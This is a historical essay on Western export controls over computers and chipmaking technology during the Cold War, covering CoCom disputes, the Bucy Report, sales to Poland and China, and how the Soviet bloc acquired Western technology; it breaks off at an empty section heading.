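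A fault at any one step can ruin a chip. If a process has 100 steps and 99 per cent of the chips survive each one, about 37 per cent (0.99¹⁰⁰) will work at the end. If only 97 per cent survive each step, about 5 per cent will work, and the factory has to process nearly eight times as many wafers for the same output. Real faults are not spread so evenly, but losses still compound across steps, so a country can make good chips in a laboratory and still fail to mass-produce them.

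Missing equipment can harm chip production as much as badly run equipment. In a mid-1980s smuggling case, American prosecutors accused two officers of a Spanish company of agreeing to supply Cuba with a complete chip factory, using American equipment. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets, Cubans Got Advanced U.S. Technology* quoted a man who believed that the plant never went into production, because the Cubans "didn't get everything they needed". This is weak evidence, since the company's settlement with the authorities stated that Cuba already had a semiconductor plant.

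### Chip lines for Poland and Romania

The transistor sale was the first phase of a French industrial deal with Poland worth about $100 million. *Conversation with French Charge*, a memorandum by the White House official Sonnenfeldt, records a French diplomat's assurance that France did not intend to bypass CoCom. The diplomat also argued that the equipment was simple enough for Soviet or East European suppliers to provide. President Nixon agreed to the transistor sale in October 1969.

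In June 1970 France asked CoCom to approve the second phase, in which Poland would make integrated circuits (many transistors combined on one piece of silicon). The Polish plant would copy part of a factory in Grenoble. The United States objected that October, and France invited American experts to see the factory. The French said that it had one line that could make military-quality circuits and a separate line for a lower, civilian grade, and that Poland would get only the civilian line.

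Davis and Kissinger (1971), in *French Proposal to Manufacture Integrated Circuits in Poland*, recorded that the agencies in Washington still disagreed after the visit about what the expert's report implied. The State Department thought the sale was unlikely to be dangerous and worried about relations with France. The Defense Department expected it to help Poland and the Soviet Union produce cheap, high-quality circuits for military use, and the CIA backed that analysis. The Commerce Department also saw a security risk, and objected to approving a foreign sale in a market it was closing to American firms. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, recommended refusing the sale, and Nixon did. One of Kissinger's reasons was that the French had not been cooperative enough on Southeast Asia to earn a political favour.

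Britain then proposed a similar sale by Ferranti, a British electronics firm, and the United States objected to that too. By March 1972 both allies were pressing Nixon to reconsider. Samuels valued the French sale at $7–8 million and the British one at $6 million in a memorandum to the president, *Export of Integrated Circuit Technology to Eastern Europe*. Each sale combined machinery with technical help and would let Poland move from pilot to mass production. The Poles said they wanted circuits for television sets, desk calculators and small computers.

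Samuels reported that the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe could make integrated circuits in laboratories and pilot programmes but had failed to mass-produce them, and were at least five years behind the United States. The British and French replied that Poland would manage mass production on its own within several years. They thought it better to help Poland under agreed conditions than to drive it into closer cooperation with Moscow.

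Washington was also deciding whether to let Romania buy $200,000 worth of American machines to test integrated circuits from a French-built production line. In 1969 France had announced plans to help Romania make the circuits and the computer that would use them, the IRIS-50, and had refused to submit the plan to CoCom. Commerce had turned down the Romanian request in 1971. Yet it was also considering an application to sell Bulgaria $10.5 million of finished circuits for desk calculators, which the existing rules allowed it to approve. The test machines were worth about a fiftieth as much as the Bulgarian order, but they would have helped Romania make its own circuits.

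Commerce wanted to make this distinction policy, refusing Poland and Romania the technology and equipment while allowing more sales of finished circuits for civilian use. The State Department preferred to approve the factories with conditions. Defense wanted to refuse the factories and to avoid relying on other governments' promises.

On 29 March 1972 Nixon lifted the objection to the French sale. Kissinger (1972), in *Letter From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, asked the French foreign minister to obtain Poland's assurances, before concluding the sale, that it would not pass the technology to other communist countries, export the finished circuits to them without permission, or use the circuits for military purposes. Britain also got a favourable decision, though the notes to Nixon's *Message From President Nixon to British Prime Minister Heath* record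 American irritation at its "pressure tactics". These papers show that the United States consented, but not that Poland went on to mass-produce anything.

### The Bucy Report

Four years later, a group of industry executives and officials told the Pentagon that sales of this kind should have been its main concern. Their report, the Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), became known as the Bucy Report after the group's chairman, J. Fred Bucy of the chipmaker Texas Instruments. The group had four subcommittees, on airframes, jet engines, instruments and solid-state devices (which include chips), and Gordon Moore of Intel sat on the last. All four subcommittees concluded that the know-how to design and manufacture a product mattered far more than the product.

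They reasoned that a buyer of a finished product gains little beyond the use of it, because taking it apart is rarely a good way to learn current manufacturing methods. A buyer who learns how to make the product can produce it in quantity, make related products and use the same knowledge to develop further advances. The supplier cannot take back what it has taught, though it can still refuse to ship the next machine or withdraw its engineers.

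The group ranked 17 ways of transferring technology by how well they worked. Turnkey factories, which a supplier builds and hands over ready to run, came first, followed by licences with extensive teaching and by joint ventures. Processing equipment ranked sixth when sold with know-how and eleventh without it. Ordinary product sales were fourteenth and trade exhibits last. The group admitted that the ranking was "obviously arbitrary", though the four subcommittees had largely agreed on it.

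Bare equipment ranked eleventh, but the group made an important exception for "keystone" equipment, which it considered riskier to sell. A keystone machine completes a production line and allows a factory to use the rest of it fully. The buyer may learn little from the machine but still gain a great deal if it already has the general-purpose equipment that makes up the rest of the line. Computer-controlled processing, inspection and test machines were often keystone equipment, and the Romanian testers would probably have qualified.

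The group also wanted officials to consider how far a sale would advance the buyer. It thought they could approve technology that offered only the next small improvement, since the buyer would soon reach it anyway. They should refuse a conceptual leap, or enough small improvements at once to have the same effect. By this test, it seems officials should have refused a sale that would move Poland from pilot lines to mass production, unless the British and French were right that the Poles had almost reached that stage already.

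The US Commerce Department received more than 200 license applications a day, 20 to 25 of them for communist countries, and seemed to give a routine product sale as much attention as a plan to teach someone a manufacturing process. The Defense Science Board's group recommended approving most product sales quickly and drastically shortening the CoCom list, to leave time for the few cases that would transfer know-how. It also advised against trusting promises, like those Nixon had asked Poland for, about how a buyer would use know-how or manufacturing equipment.

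The evidence for all this was mainly the members' own experience, and many of them worked for companies that would benefit. A manufacturer wants quick licences for its products, and has good reason to want the government to stop rivals from selling know-how that it regards as its own. The report said that rivals were selling such know-how in three of the four industries, all except jet engines.

Later evidence supports the central claim, at least for chips. Soviet computer makers could work out what a Western computer did, and they had spent years on functional duplication, which means building machines that run the same software as foreign models. But by 1991, according to the National Academies subpanel on computers, the Soviets admitted that their microelectronics industry could no longer make the components this required.

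### The Militarily Critical Technologies List

In the late 1970s the Defense Department turned Bucy's argument into the Militarily Critical Technologies List, a guide for export decisions. It covered fifteen broad areas, including computer networking, software, sensors and advanced optics. The Bucy group had wanted fewer controls on products and stricter ones on know-how, but according to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, the new approach widened the controls.

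Know-how has no obvious civilian or military version. An official can ask who is buying a particular computer and decide that a payroll office is an acceptable customer. It is much harder to make that decision about the method for making the computer's chips, because a factory that learns the method can use it for calculators this year and missile guidance the next. Once governments set out to control the method, they have grounds for restricting almost anything that depends on it.

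One passage in the Bucy Report warned that even commercial computers gave the Soviets practice in running large, complex systems. *Hard Then, Harder Now* treats the passage as an argument for controlling computers in general, but its point in context was narrower. The Bucy group was explaining why inspections and other safeguards could not stop a buyer's staff from learning on the job, and it still wanted most product sales to go through quickly. Even so, anyone who wanted broader controls could easily quote the passage. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States urged its CoCom partners to restrict personal computers more tightly, including models in common commercial use.

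The United States also used Bucy's terms when it prepared for the 1979 review of CoCom's own list. According to *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, the American technical groups had to examine existing controls on the design and manufacture of each item and identify "critical technologies and keystone equipment".

A list this broad needs constant revision by people who know the technology. The Pentagon kept it going long after CoCom closed, but in 2011 it cut the list's funding, which had earlier been $4 million. DefenceTalk's *DOD Assessment Needed to Determine Requirement for Critical Technologies List* reported that the list was out of date and no longer being updated.

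### The July 1984 agreement

The Bucy group had noticed that some CoCom governments could legally control exports of products but not of technical data, a gap that no American list could fill. A firm in such a country might need a licence to ship a machine to Moscow but not to send the drawings for it.

On 12 July 1984, CoCom's members promised to ban exports to the Soviet bloc of the designs and blueprints for making computers. The same agreement raised the performance ceiling for finished computers. Richard Perle, the assistant secretary of defense who handled the subject, told reporters it was a major success, according to The Wall Street Journal. The agreement was close to what Bucy's group had proposed, which was to release more products and withhold more know-how. American firms had sold the Soviet bloc only $13 million of computers and $2 million of semiconductor devices in 1983, though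 Commerce officials expected electronics sales to rise markedly.

The agreement's effect depended on what governments did next. A CoCom technical committee still had to work out the details that September, and the other members were then expected to write their own regulations. Perle's department also had a stake in the agreement, and Commerce officials disputed its reading of the agreement's performance ceiling.

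The ban also covered only part of what Bucy meant by know-how. He and his colleagues were thinking of what a supplier's engineers teach a buyer over several years, as the buyer runs into problems and asks questions. Blueprints contain little of this. Restricting them could still slow a buyer down, but restricting training, consulting and factory construction would probably have slowed it more.

### Why control a tool for longer than a computer?

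The National Academies subpanel had two reasons for exempting manufacturing equipment from the automatic expiry it proposed for other controls.

Chipmaking equipment stays useful for longer than computers do. Computer products typically had a useful life of five to eight years, and a new personal computer might supersede the old model in 18 months. Factories keep making older chips long after better ones appear, because cheap mass-market goods use them and owners of existing machines need them for upgrades. Equipment that is no longer good enough to make the newest chips can therefore still supply a large industry.

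The subpanel's other reason was that withholding tools limits a country's ability to build its own factories. A working production line can make chips for thousands of computers, while smuggling in a computer adds only one.

However, the tools' long life also creates problems for the authorities. A tool that escapes control can serve its new owner for many years, if the owner can get parts and keep it running. And if licences last as long as the machines, as the subpanel wanted, the authorities have more machines to track every year, as new ones are built and old ones change owners. The Soviet bloc did obtain chipmaking tools illegally, so their size and complexity did not always prevent smuggling.

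Even so, equipment was easier to control than information. The subpanel pointed out that anyone with one copy of a program could smuggle it abroad or send it over a telephone line. It did not expect any law to stop unauthorised flows of technical data over computer networks, and thought the owner's security had to be the first defence. It still recommended tight controls on source code, the form of a program that engineers can read and modify, when the software was not on general sale. Chip designs and process instructions can travel in the same way, so the 1984 promise on blueprints seems to have become harder to keep each year.

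Skill is harder to transfer. The Defense Science Board's group thought that detailed know-how took too much effort to acquire for anyone to give it away by accident. Galeev and Sastry argue in *The Cold War History of Export Controls* that the Soviet Union suffered badly from its lack of access to American computer engineers. They mention two exceptions, Joel Barr and Alfred Sarant, who made rare breakthroughs possible there.

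Governments had difficulty controlling know-how that people carried across borders, because customs could not inspect it like cargo. The Bucy group worried about Americans who took consulting jobs in communist countries and about citizens of those countries who trained at advanced American institutes. Export law applied to both if the technology was American, but the people involved might not know that, and the government might never learn what they had taught.

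## Why did the allies disagree about what to sell?

CoCom's members disagreed about dual-use sales, such as the chip factories that France and Britain hoped to build in Poland. American officials were more willing than their allies to refuse a sale because of its indirect military benefit to the buyer. The United States also had less to lose, since it sold little to the Soviet Union. It had more to lose from refusing computer sales, because American firms led the world in making computers and wanted to export them too.

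### Britain's slower computers

Britain badly wanted to keep its computer industry. *Computers for China* (Gong, 2025), a history of the allies' computer sales to Beijing, reports that the government paid about half of the companies' research costs under one scheme during the 1960s. Later in the decade, the government merged several struggling firms into International Computers Limited (ICL). IBM already had 70 to 80 per cent of the world market, so ICL needed any customers it could find.

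In April 1968 Soviet officials offered to buy mid-range computers in bulk from ICL, a British computer maker, and to give Britain a monopoly of the Soviet market. That market was supposedly worth £200 million, almost ten times the government's annual subsidy to ICL. Aldrich's *GCHQ and UK Computer Policy* describes how the deal collapsed. The Americans warned the prime minister, Harold Wilson, that they would regard it as a breach of CoCom, and threatened to stop exporting computer components to Britain, including those ICL used. Wilson at first meant to stand firm, but he gave way after British diplomats found themselves shut out of defence and trade discussions.

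That October a member of Parliament asked whether CoCom should compensate countries for the exports they lost. Hansard (1968), the parliamentary record, shows that Tony Benn, the minister of technology, would not even say which governments had objected to British sales. The arrangement had a real weakness, because all member countries shared the security benefit of a refusal but the country whose firm had found the buyer bore the whole commercial loss.

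Britain tried again in CoCom the next month, proposing looser controls on computers not for space exploration or weapons and citing civilian uses such as censuses and geological surveys. The American delegate replied that communist governments might use advanced machines to develop nuclear weapons and deliver missiles. In January 1969 British officials told the State Department that they could accept tighter limits on component technology and production equipment, but were "not in the mood" to restrict finished computers further. CoCom's members made a similar bargain in July 1984.

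Aldrich writes that ICL concentrated on its home market after 1968, but the company still wanted to sell to the Soviet Union. In October 1970 a Foreign Office minister told Parliament that Britain was discussing ways to make computer sales easier, with safeguards on how the machines were used (Hansard, 1970). In December Wilson's successor, Edward Heath, asked President Nixon about ICL's proposed sale of two 1906A computers, worth over £5 million, to the Institute of High Energy Physics at Serpukhov. In July 1971 Heath announced that the United States had withdrawn its objection and that the contract would contain conditions to ensure peaceful use (Hansard, 1971).

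In *Computers and the Cold War*, a Wilson Center summary of his research, the historian Frank Cain argues that Washington deliberately let Britain export its slower computers to keep it engaged with CoCom, while strictly controlling the faster ones. Allied pressure had already had some effect before the ICL offer. In *Minding the Gap*, a thesis on Soviet computing, Cappiello (2010) says it led the United States to decide in 1967 to license production lines for low-performance computers in Eastern Europe.

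### What the other allies had at stake

West Germany had the most trade to protect. Foreign trade made up 30 per cent of its national product in the late 1970s, and communist countries other than East Germany accounted for 5.7 per cent of that trade in 1978. That share was modest, but some industries depended heavily on trade with these countries. *The East-West Trade Policies of America's CoCom Allies*, a companion to OTA's 1979 account of CoCom, reports that about a third of West German machine-tool exports went to communist countries. The government claimed that trade with the East supported 300,000 jobs.

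West Germany also had political reasons for trading. Until 1969 its chancellors had tried withholding trade to win Soviet concessions on reunifying Germany, with little success. Willy Brandt's government and its successors preferred to keep trade and politics apart, though they would offer economic favours for small concessions. They wanted better relations with East Germany, and they were quietly securing the emigration of about 60,000 ethnic Germans a year from the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe. A public quarrel over exports could have endangered both.

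Still, West Germany's main business group for Eastern trade supported strict adherence to CoCom. West German officials also thought it was useful for restraining Japan, which they didn't expect to worry much about Eastern Europe because it was so far away.

French officials complained more. Some described CoCom to OTA as a relic of the Cold War that went against the spirit of détente. They wanted it to set general guidelines and leave individual sales to each government. One said France wanted to "judge for ourselves about how to protect France from the Russians".

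France had also been subject to American controls. After the American company General Electric bought Machines Bull, the leading French maker of large computers, American rules prevented Bull from supplying the machines France wanted for its nuclear weapons programme, according to Aldrich. Control Data later asked for a licence to sell France a CDC 7600 for the same kind of work. Kissinger wrote in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Kissinger to President Ford* that the French attached "very great practical and symbolic significance" to the machine. Since 1964, American policy had been to refuse equipment that would directly help a nuclear force not committed to NATO. French officials therefore had reason to doubt that American computer controls were aimed only at the Soviet Union.

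Japan had several reasons to accept CoCom's controls. It had a territorial dispute with Moscow, relied on the United States for its defence and did only a small share of its trade with communist countries. Its public strongly opposed arms exports. Tokyo could also sometimes cite CoCom's list to refuse Chinese or Soviet requests for something it did not want to sell. But Japan's computer makers were becoming serious rivals to IBM, and *Multilateral Export Control Policy* expected Japanese officials to grow more suspicious that American objections were meant to protect American sales. It reported little or no support in Tokyo for tighter controls.

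The allies also disagreed about what trade did to the Soviet Union. Some Europeans thought that selling technology to the Soviets made them depend on the West, while an embargo would push them to become self-sufficient. Others argued that the Soviet Union would have been a more formidable military opponent without CoCom. Critics complained more sharply about the large quantities of wheat that American farmers sold to Moscow. They argued that Soviet factories could always build some sort of machine but nobody could replace a failed harvest, so the West should withhold grain if it was serious.

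### The exceptions record

American officials were the strictest in judging other countries' sales, but they also made a large share of the requests for exceptions. The table gives OTA's figures for the requests that CoCom considered.

| | 1974 | 1975 | 1976 | 1977 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 1,380 | 1,798 | 1,057 | 1,087 |
| American requests | 567 | 798 | 457 | 419 |
| Approved | 1,243 | 1,646 | 884 | 836 |
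| Refused | 12 | 22 | 36 | 31 |
| Withdrawn | 16 | 36 | 36 | 44 |
| Pending | 109 | 94 | 101 | 176 |

The members refused fewer than 1 per cent of requests in 1974 and just under 3 per cent in 1977. The United States objected in all but one of the cases refused in 1977. OTA counted 101 refusals over the four years, and none was of an American request. American exporters had to satisfy officials in Washington before their cases reached Paris, and those officials were stricter than the delegates there.

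A low refusal rate is weak evidence that CoCom blocked little. Governments had no reason to submit a request they were sure to lose, and they could withdraw one that was going badly. In 1976 members approved 84 per cent of requests by number but only 36 per cent by value ($162 million out of $446 million). They refused requests worth $24 million. Governments withdrew another 36 requests worth $187 million, so counting only refusals would miss most of the trade that CoCom may have blocked that year. The withdrawn requests averaged about $5 million each, while the average approved request was worth less than $200,000. OTA does not say why governments withdrew them, and some buyers may have changed their minds. The following year withdrawals came to only $9 million.

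Computers made up more than half the value of the exceptions CoCom approved in each year from 1974 to 1977, though OTA's figures give different shares. OTA puts approved computer exports at $120 million in 1974, $147 million in 1975, $123 million in 1976 and $168 million in 1977. Its separate figures for approved exceptions of all kinds are $119 million, $185 million, $162 million and $214 million. The two sets cannot have counted quite the same things, since computers alone exceed the total for 1974. The percentages OTA printed beside its computer figures don't match either. It gives computers 63 per cent of the 1977 total, but dividing $168 million by $214 million gives 79 per cent. For some earlier years OTA left out a few very large sales that never took place, but this does not explain the 1977 difference.

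Commercial interests also explain why the United States, the strictest member, asked for so many exceptions. Computers were among the most frequent entries on the embargo list, and American firms were often the buyer's first choice or the only possible supplier. The value of approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977, so these firms had a good deal to gain from them, even though their own government wanted to keep the controls tight.

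This looked like hypocrisy to Europeans, and American delays, which could lose their firms customers, made it look worse. GAO examined 76 exception requests that had reached the US government in 1977 and found that the United States reserved its opinion on more cases, and for longer, than other members did. The American delegation in Paris often could not explain the delay, and some officials in Washington did not know about the deadlines. A few Europeans suspected that the Americans were holding up competitors on purpose, but OTA thought that most had come to blame the bureaucracy, which was probably fairer.

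### The TASS computer

In 1978 Sperry-Univac, an American manufacturer, was waiting for a licence to sell a computer system to TASS, the Soviet state news agency, which planned to use it for the 1980 Moscow Olympics. The message-switching system would receive messages from many senders and forward each to the right place. Military headquarters need to do much the same thing. The press report *Sperry Univac Computers Might Carry News of Moscow Olympics* quoted a computer-industry source who said that some such systems "can be modified very easily" for military communications.

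That would have been an ordinary reason to refuse a licence. Washington had recently refused to let Control Data sell a Cyber 76, a $13 million computer, for weather research in Moscow. According to Time, President Jimmy Carter at first favoured the sale, but Defense Department scientists objected. American intelligence agencies were then using a related model, the Cyber 74, to interpret satellite data and break codes.

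Carter cancelled the TASS sale for another reason. He wanted to retaliate after Soviet courts convicted dissidents, including Anatoly Shcharansky and Alexander Ginzburg, in July 1978. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Carter Takes Economic Action Against the Soviet Union* reported that he told members of Congress about the decision at the White House. He seemed ready to let another American firm, Dresser Industries, go ahead with a $144 million plant to make drill bits for oil wells. Senator Frank Church, who was there, said everyone approved of cancelling the sale, but he doubted it would work because direct reprisals of this kind had failed before.

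In April 1979 Carter reversed the decision, but the contract eventually went to a French firm. French officials criticised the original refusal anyway, and West German officials mentioned the episode to OTA with some bewilderment. They could plan around a rule about message-switching computers, but they could not predict which exports the White House would stop after the next political trial in Moscow. American re-export controls could extend such a decision to their own companies.

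The president seems to have used a security control to protest about human rights, which gave the sale to an ally. Some Europeans suspected that Washington had blocked Sperry-Univac's licence until foreign competitors gave up, and then granted it. This is hard to believe, since a competitor won the order.

### Steel pipe, grain and the Siberian pipeline

The United States had tried before to stop an energy project by pressing its allies. In November 1962 it wanted them to withhold large-diameter steel pipe for the Friendship pipeline, which was to carry Soviet oil to Eastern Europe. It took the proposal to NATO because it knew Britain would block it in CoCom. The West German government forced its companies to cancel contracts they had already signed. Britain ignored the embargo, and Italy and Japan (which was not in NATO) kept selling pipe. The Soviet Union finished the pipeline about a year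 late and expanded its own pipe industry. West German firms remembered that the embargo had cost them sales.

American policy hardened again after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979. Carter stopped part of the country's grain sales to the Soviet Union. This was in effect the test of seriousness that Europeans had proposed. American farmers protested loudly, and Ronald Reagan later lifted the embargo. OTA's *Technology and East-West Trade* (1983) judged that the embargo probably cost the American economy at least as much as it cost the Soviet economy, and the Soviet Union seemed to have found other main suppliers.

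Reagan's administration pressed the allies to widen CoCom's controls, and said it was succeeding case by case. The Office of Technology Assessment thought a wholesale change in the allies' attitude unlikely. The 1984 agreement on computers later gave the administration some of what it wanted.

The worst quarrel of the period was over natural gas. West Germany, France and Italy planned to import it through a new pipeline from western Siberia, built largely with European and Japanese equipment. They wanted a new source of energy and, during a recession, orders for their factories. Reagan opposed the project. After the Polish government declared martial law in December 1981, he restricted American exports of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. In June 1982, just after a summit at Versailles where the allies had tried to agree on East-West trade, he extended the controls to the foreign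 subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign firms using American technology under licence. The order covered even contracts these companies had already signed.

France, Britain, West Germany and Italy defied the US controls, and Washington imposed sanctions on several companies that violated them. The US government lifted the controls in November 1982, after the allies agreed to joint studies of trade with the Soviet Union. Even in Washington, informed people gave different accounts of what the studies were supposed to do.

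Some observers claimed that the controls had significantly delayed the pipeline and cost Moscow foreign currency, while others doubted it. The damage to relations among the allies is easier to see. The Europeans pointed out that Reagan was asking them to give up equipment sales, in which they had the largest stake, when he had resumed the grain sales that American farmers had the largest stake in. OTA asked whether the United States should be using export controls "as much to inconvenience and modify the policies of its allies" as to put pressure on Moscow.

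We can learn little about how CoCom handled its own lists from the two pipeline disputes, because the Americans took the first to NATO and fought the second under their own export law. In both cases they were trying to impose a policy that any ally could have vetoed in CoCom, where decisions had to be unanimous.

### Re-export controls and the cost to exporters

The 1982 order was an extreme use of a power that constantly annoyed the allies. American re-export controls often applied even to sales between Western countries, and West German officials told OTA that the licences were slow and unpredictable. The American list was longer than CoCom's, and Washington could also refuse a licence for political reasons that made little sense abroad. The French also believed that American corporations could avoid the stricter American rules by exporting through their European subsidiaries, while French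 firms had to wait for permission to resell American technology.

Over time the controls also hurt American suppliers. Seymour Goodman, a computer scientist who led a 1988 study for the National Research Council, said European executives had frequently told him they chose Japanese products over American ones to avoid the paperwork (Markoff 1988, *U.S. Shift Urged On Export Rules For Technology*). The controls mostly affected firms selling chips and other components to computer makers in Europe and Asia, which were much larger markets than the Soviet Union.

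Executives have an interest in blaming regulation for lost sales, and a customer may have other reasons to prefer a Japanese chip. But the executives' account fits what happened in oil and gas, where several American firms lost valuable business, perhaps permanently, after the government cancelled deals it had already approved. OTA thought the indirect costs of such controls might well exceed the direct ones but would be impossible to measure, even afterwards, because no one can count the contracts that foreign companies never offered to American suppliers.

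### China

CoCom's treatment of China shows that its controls depended partly on what members thought of the buyer. The stricter limits on China from the Korean War years, known as the "China differential", ended in 1957, but a smaller differential followed in 1968–69. Members simplified the licensing of 42 items, including computers, for the Soviet Union but not for China, hoping to hinder Chinese nuclear weapons tests. In 1968 the American delegation wanted no controlled computers sold to China, but Japan, which had been trading with China for years, told the State Department that tighter controls were unacceptable.

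Nixon's opening to Beijing undid most of this. In April 1971 he lifted the American embargo on trade in non-strategic goods, and within months the allies were competing for orders. When Japan's prime minister, Tanaka Kakuei, was preparing to visit China in September 1972, a Japanese manufacturer suggested that he take computers as gifts. Tanaka's office liked the idea but could not get CoCom to approve it. In March 1974 the United States stopped treating China more strictly than the Soviet Union in its own computer rules. The same decision, *U. S. Policy on the Export of Computers to Communist Countries*, raised the limit for simplified approval from a PDR of 8 million bits a second to 32 million. A year later CoCom had removed 41 of the 42 items from the differential, leaving only the computer.

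Even under equal treatment, sales could be slow and difficult. In 1974 the French subsidiary of Control Data, which had been bidding against the company's Canadian subsidiary, agreed to sell China a Cyber 172 for $6.7 million to process data from offshore oil exploration. France needed American consent, which took until October 1976. The main obstacle was the safeguards. Washington wanted to limit the computer's official use to the seismic data centre for at least three years, and Beijing would not accept inspectors. They settled on a company technician, who would stay for 18 months but would not have unrestricted access to the machine. The computer reached China in September 1979, about five years after the contract.

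CoCom members seem to have been capable of caring as much about who got to license a sale as about whether it was safe. When the United States asked CoCom to approve IBM's 1978 sale of a 370/138 computer to a Chinese factory, the Japanese delegate objected to who had submitted the request, not to the computer. IBM's Japanese subsidiary had assembled the machine, and its main parts came from outside the United States. The Americans withdrew their request, Japan applied instead, and CoCom approved the sale.

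By then some American officials had begun to see China as a counterweight to the Soviet Union. French and West German officials disliked the idea of favouring China, and some in Bonn feared that CoCom would collapse if it stopped treating communist countries alike. Carter's government began favouring China anyway. In February 1979 it adopted a policy of asking allies to raise sensitive sales to China directly with Washington, at the highest political level, rather than in CoCom or NATO. In October the Defense Department revised its guidelines so that it could approve certain computers for China that it would refuse to the Soviet Union.

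After the invasion of Afghanistan, the United States proposed that CoCom treat China more favourably. Norway and the Netherlands quickly agreed at a meeting in April 1980. France wanted more discussion, and used the occasion to request approval of three export licences that the Americans had been holding up. The members soon reached a broad consensus, and CoCom survived.

In May 1982 the United States and Japan agreed to let China buy the IBM 3033 and the Hitachi M-180. Gong describes both as advanced enough to help with nuclear weapons development, the use American delegates had cited in 1968 to justify a total ban. By the late 1980s American rules for China allowed a processing data rate (PDR) more than three times the ceiling CoCom set for the Soviet bloc in 1984.

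### Why CoCom lasted anyway

OTA concluded in 1979 that CoCom had worked with reasonable success for nearly 30 years, even though the allies disagreed and it could not punish anyone. American officials said privately that it worked surprisingly well.

The best evidence that the allies took the controls seriously is how often they asked for consent. No treaty obliged Heath to raise the sale of two computers with the White House, or France to wait more than a year for an answer on the Cyber 172. France did sometimes evade the controls. According to Gong, it sent China a missile-tracking camera through a Swiss subsidiary in 1972. The machine-tool sales that came to light in the 1980s were much more serious. Nobody knows how many other violations there were, because CoCom was secret and governments dealt with violations privately.

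American power accounts for part of this restraint. ICL needed American components, and the Cyber 172 was an American design from an American company's subsidiary. In such cases a government that defied CoCom could lose its supplies, so its patience may be weak evidence of loyalty to the committee. *Hard Then, Harder Now* draws a gloomier lesson than OTA did, because CoCom produced mistrust and jealousy even under very favourable conditions for cooperation.

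But the allies had their own reasons to keep CoCom. Officials in Bonn, Paris and Tokyo told OTA that they would restrict military technology even without it. The committee gave them some assurance that competitors were doing the same, and a regular place to discuss the restrictions. Companies helped police each other, since none wanted to lose an order to a rival that had ignored the rules.

Cooperation also cost the allies fairly little in lost sales. The Soviet Union and Eastern Europe were short of Western currency and made few goods that the West wanted to buy, so they could not have paid for much more technology even without the controls. One computer executive told OTA that his firm would have turned down a Soviet offer to build a computer in Sverdlovsk even without CoCom, because dealing with the bureaucracy and installing machines in the provinces was too much trouble.

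## How did controlled computers and chipmaking tools reach the Soviet bloc?

Commercial traders supplied most of the chipmaking equipment that the Soviet bloc acquired in bulk in violation of CoCom's rules. They bought it in the West and hid its destination. Spies brought back mainly documents and single machines. The Soviet bloc also bought some useful goods legally, including more than 3,000 minicomputers from the early 1970s to 1982, according to a CIA report reprinted in the Congressional Research Service's *Technology Transfer and National Security Issues* (1982).

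The economist Philip Hanson, in *The Soviet Union's acquisition of Western technology after Stalin*, sorts these routes by whether the technology's owner took part. He calls purchases and licences "negotiable" because, unlike copying and spying, they need a willing, legal seller. CoCom could refuse only negotiable transfers, because the others didn't go through export licensing. Diversion fell somewhere between, because the manufacturer made a sale but usually didn't know who the real buyer was.

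### The routes and what they carried

| Route | What it mostly supplied | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Legal sales | Computers, materials, some machine tools | Minicomputers; silicon for chips |
| Open literature and exchanges | Documents and advice | American space agency studies |
| Espionage | Secret documents, single samples | Papers on the F-18 fighter's radar |
| Front companies | Production equipment in quantity | Furnaces for chip factories |
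| Shipment through third countries | The same equipment, with its destination hidden | VAX computers sent by way of South Africa |
| Misuse after delivery | Military use of goods sold for civilian work | Two floating dry docks |

Open sources supplied most of the documents that Soviet collectors obtained. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) puts the total at about 100,000 documents a year, some 90 per cent of them unclassified. The collectors ordered American government studies from public clearing houses and identified at least 35 scientific conferences as sources. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Secrets Moved East* quotes a French official who thought it absurd that Soviet spies got their information largely from open sources.

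Exchange visits let Soviet specialists see factories. In *Duping the Soviets*, Gus Weiss, who worked on technology exports at the White House, recalls one such visit, which was entirely legal. Senior managers from the Soviet computer and electronics industry got a visa to see the Uranus Liquid Crystal Watch Company on Long Island. Three days before they arrived, they asked to add nearly every American computer and semiconductor firm to the trip, which left the Defense Department no time to object.

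Legal purchases could turn into smuggling when the rules changed. Before 1980 the Soviet Union openly bought hundreds of tons of electronics-grade silicon, mostly from the United States, West Germany and Japan. After those countries restricted exports, Soviet buyers kept getting it through diversion.

Misuse after delivery was easy to spot when the goods were large. In 1978 the Soviet Union took delivery of a huge floating dry dock, supposedly for civilian use, and sent it to its Pacific Fleet. A second dock went to the Northern Fleet in 1981. Misuse of computers was harder to see, but the CIA reported that military-related organisations were using some of the legally bought minicomputers.

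### How Soviet industry placed its orders

A request for a Western machine or document usually started in a design bureau belonging to one of 12 industrial ministries. It went to the Military-Industrial Commission, known by its Russian initials, VPK, which coordinated the development of all Soviet weapons. The commission compiled the requests it approved into a list that described each item, ranked its priority, set a maximum price, and often named the Western firm that had it. In the late 1970s the commission set aside about half a billion roubles a year for these purchases.

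The VPK then assigned each entry to one or more collectors, mainly the KGB (the Soviet security and intelligence service), the GRU (military intelligence) and the intelligence services of Eastern Europe. The Academy of Sciences, the Ministry of Foreign Trade and the State Committee for Science and Technology also took part, and the State Committee processed the material they all collected. The ministries evaluated the results, and the VPK reported each year to the Soviet leadership.

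In one request from the early 1980s, the Soviet electronics ministry asked for an American memory-chip tester made by Fairchild's Xincom business. It wanted a sample to copy and more for its production lines. Collectors got one, and Soviet engineers copied its design, saving several hundred man-years of work.

The KGB gave this work to Directorate T, the science and technology branch of its foreign intelligence arm. Weiss dates the directorate to 1970, but *Hard Then, Harder Now* dates it to 1963 and reports that about 1,000 KGB agents were stealing technology worldwide by the early 1980s. According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the directorate's entire staff was 1,000, with fewer than 300 abroad. The officers abroad, whom the KGB called Line X, typically posed as science attachés or trade officials.

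The GRU, Soviet military intelligence, probably did more for Soviet computer makers than the KGB's Directorate T, the best-known collector of Western technology. The Pentagon estimated that the GRU met about twice as many requests as the KGB on behalf of the radio ministry, which built large computers.

### The Farewell documents

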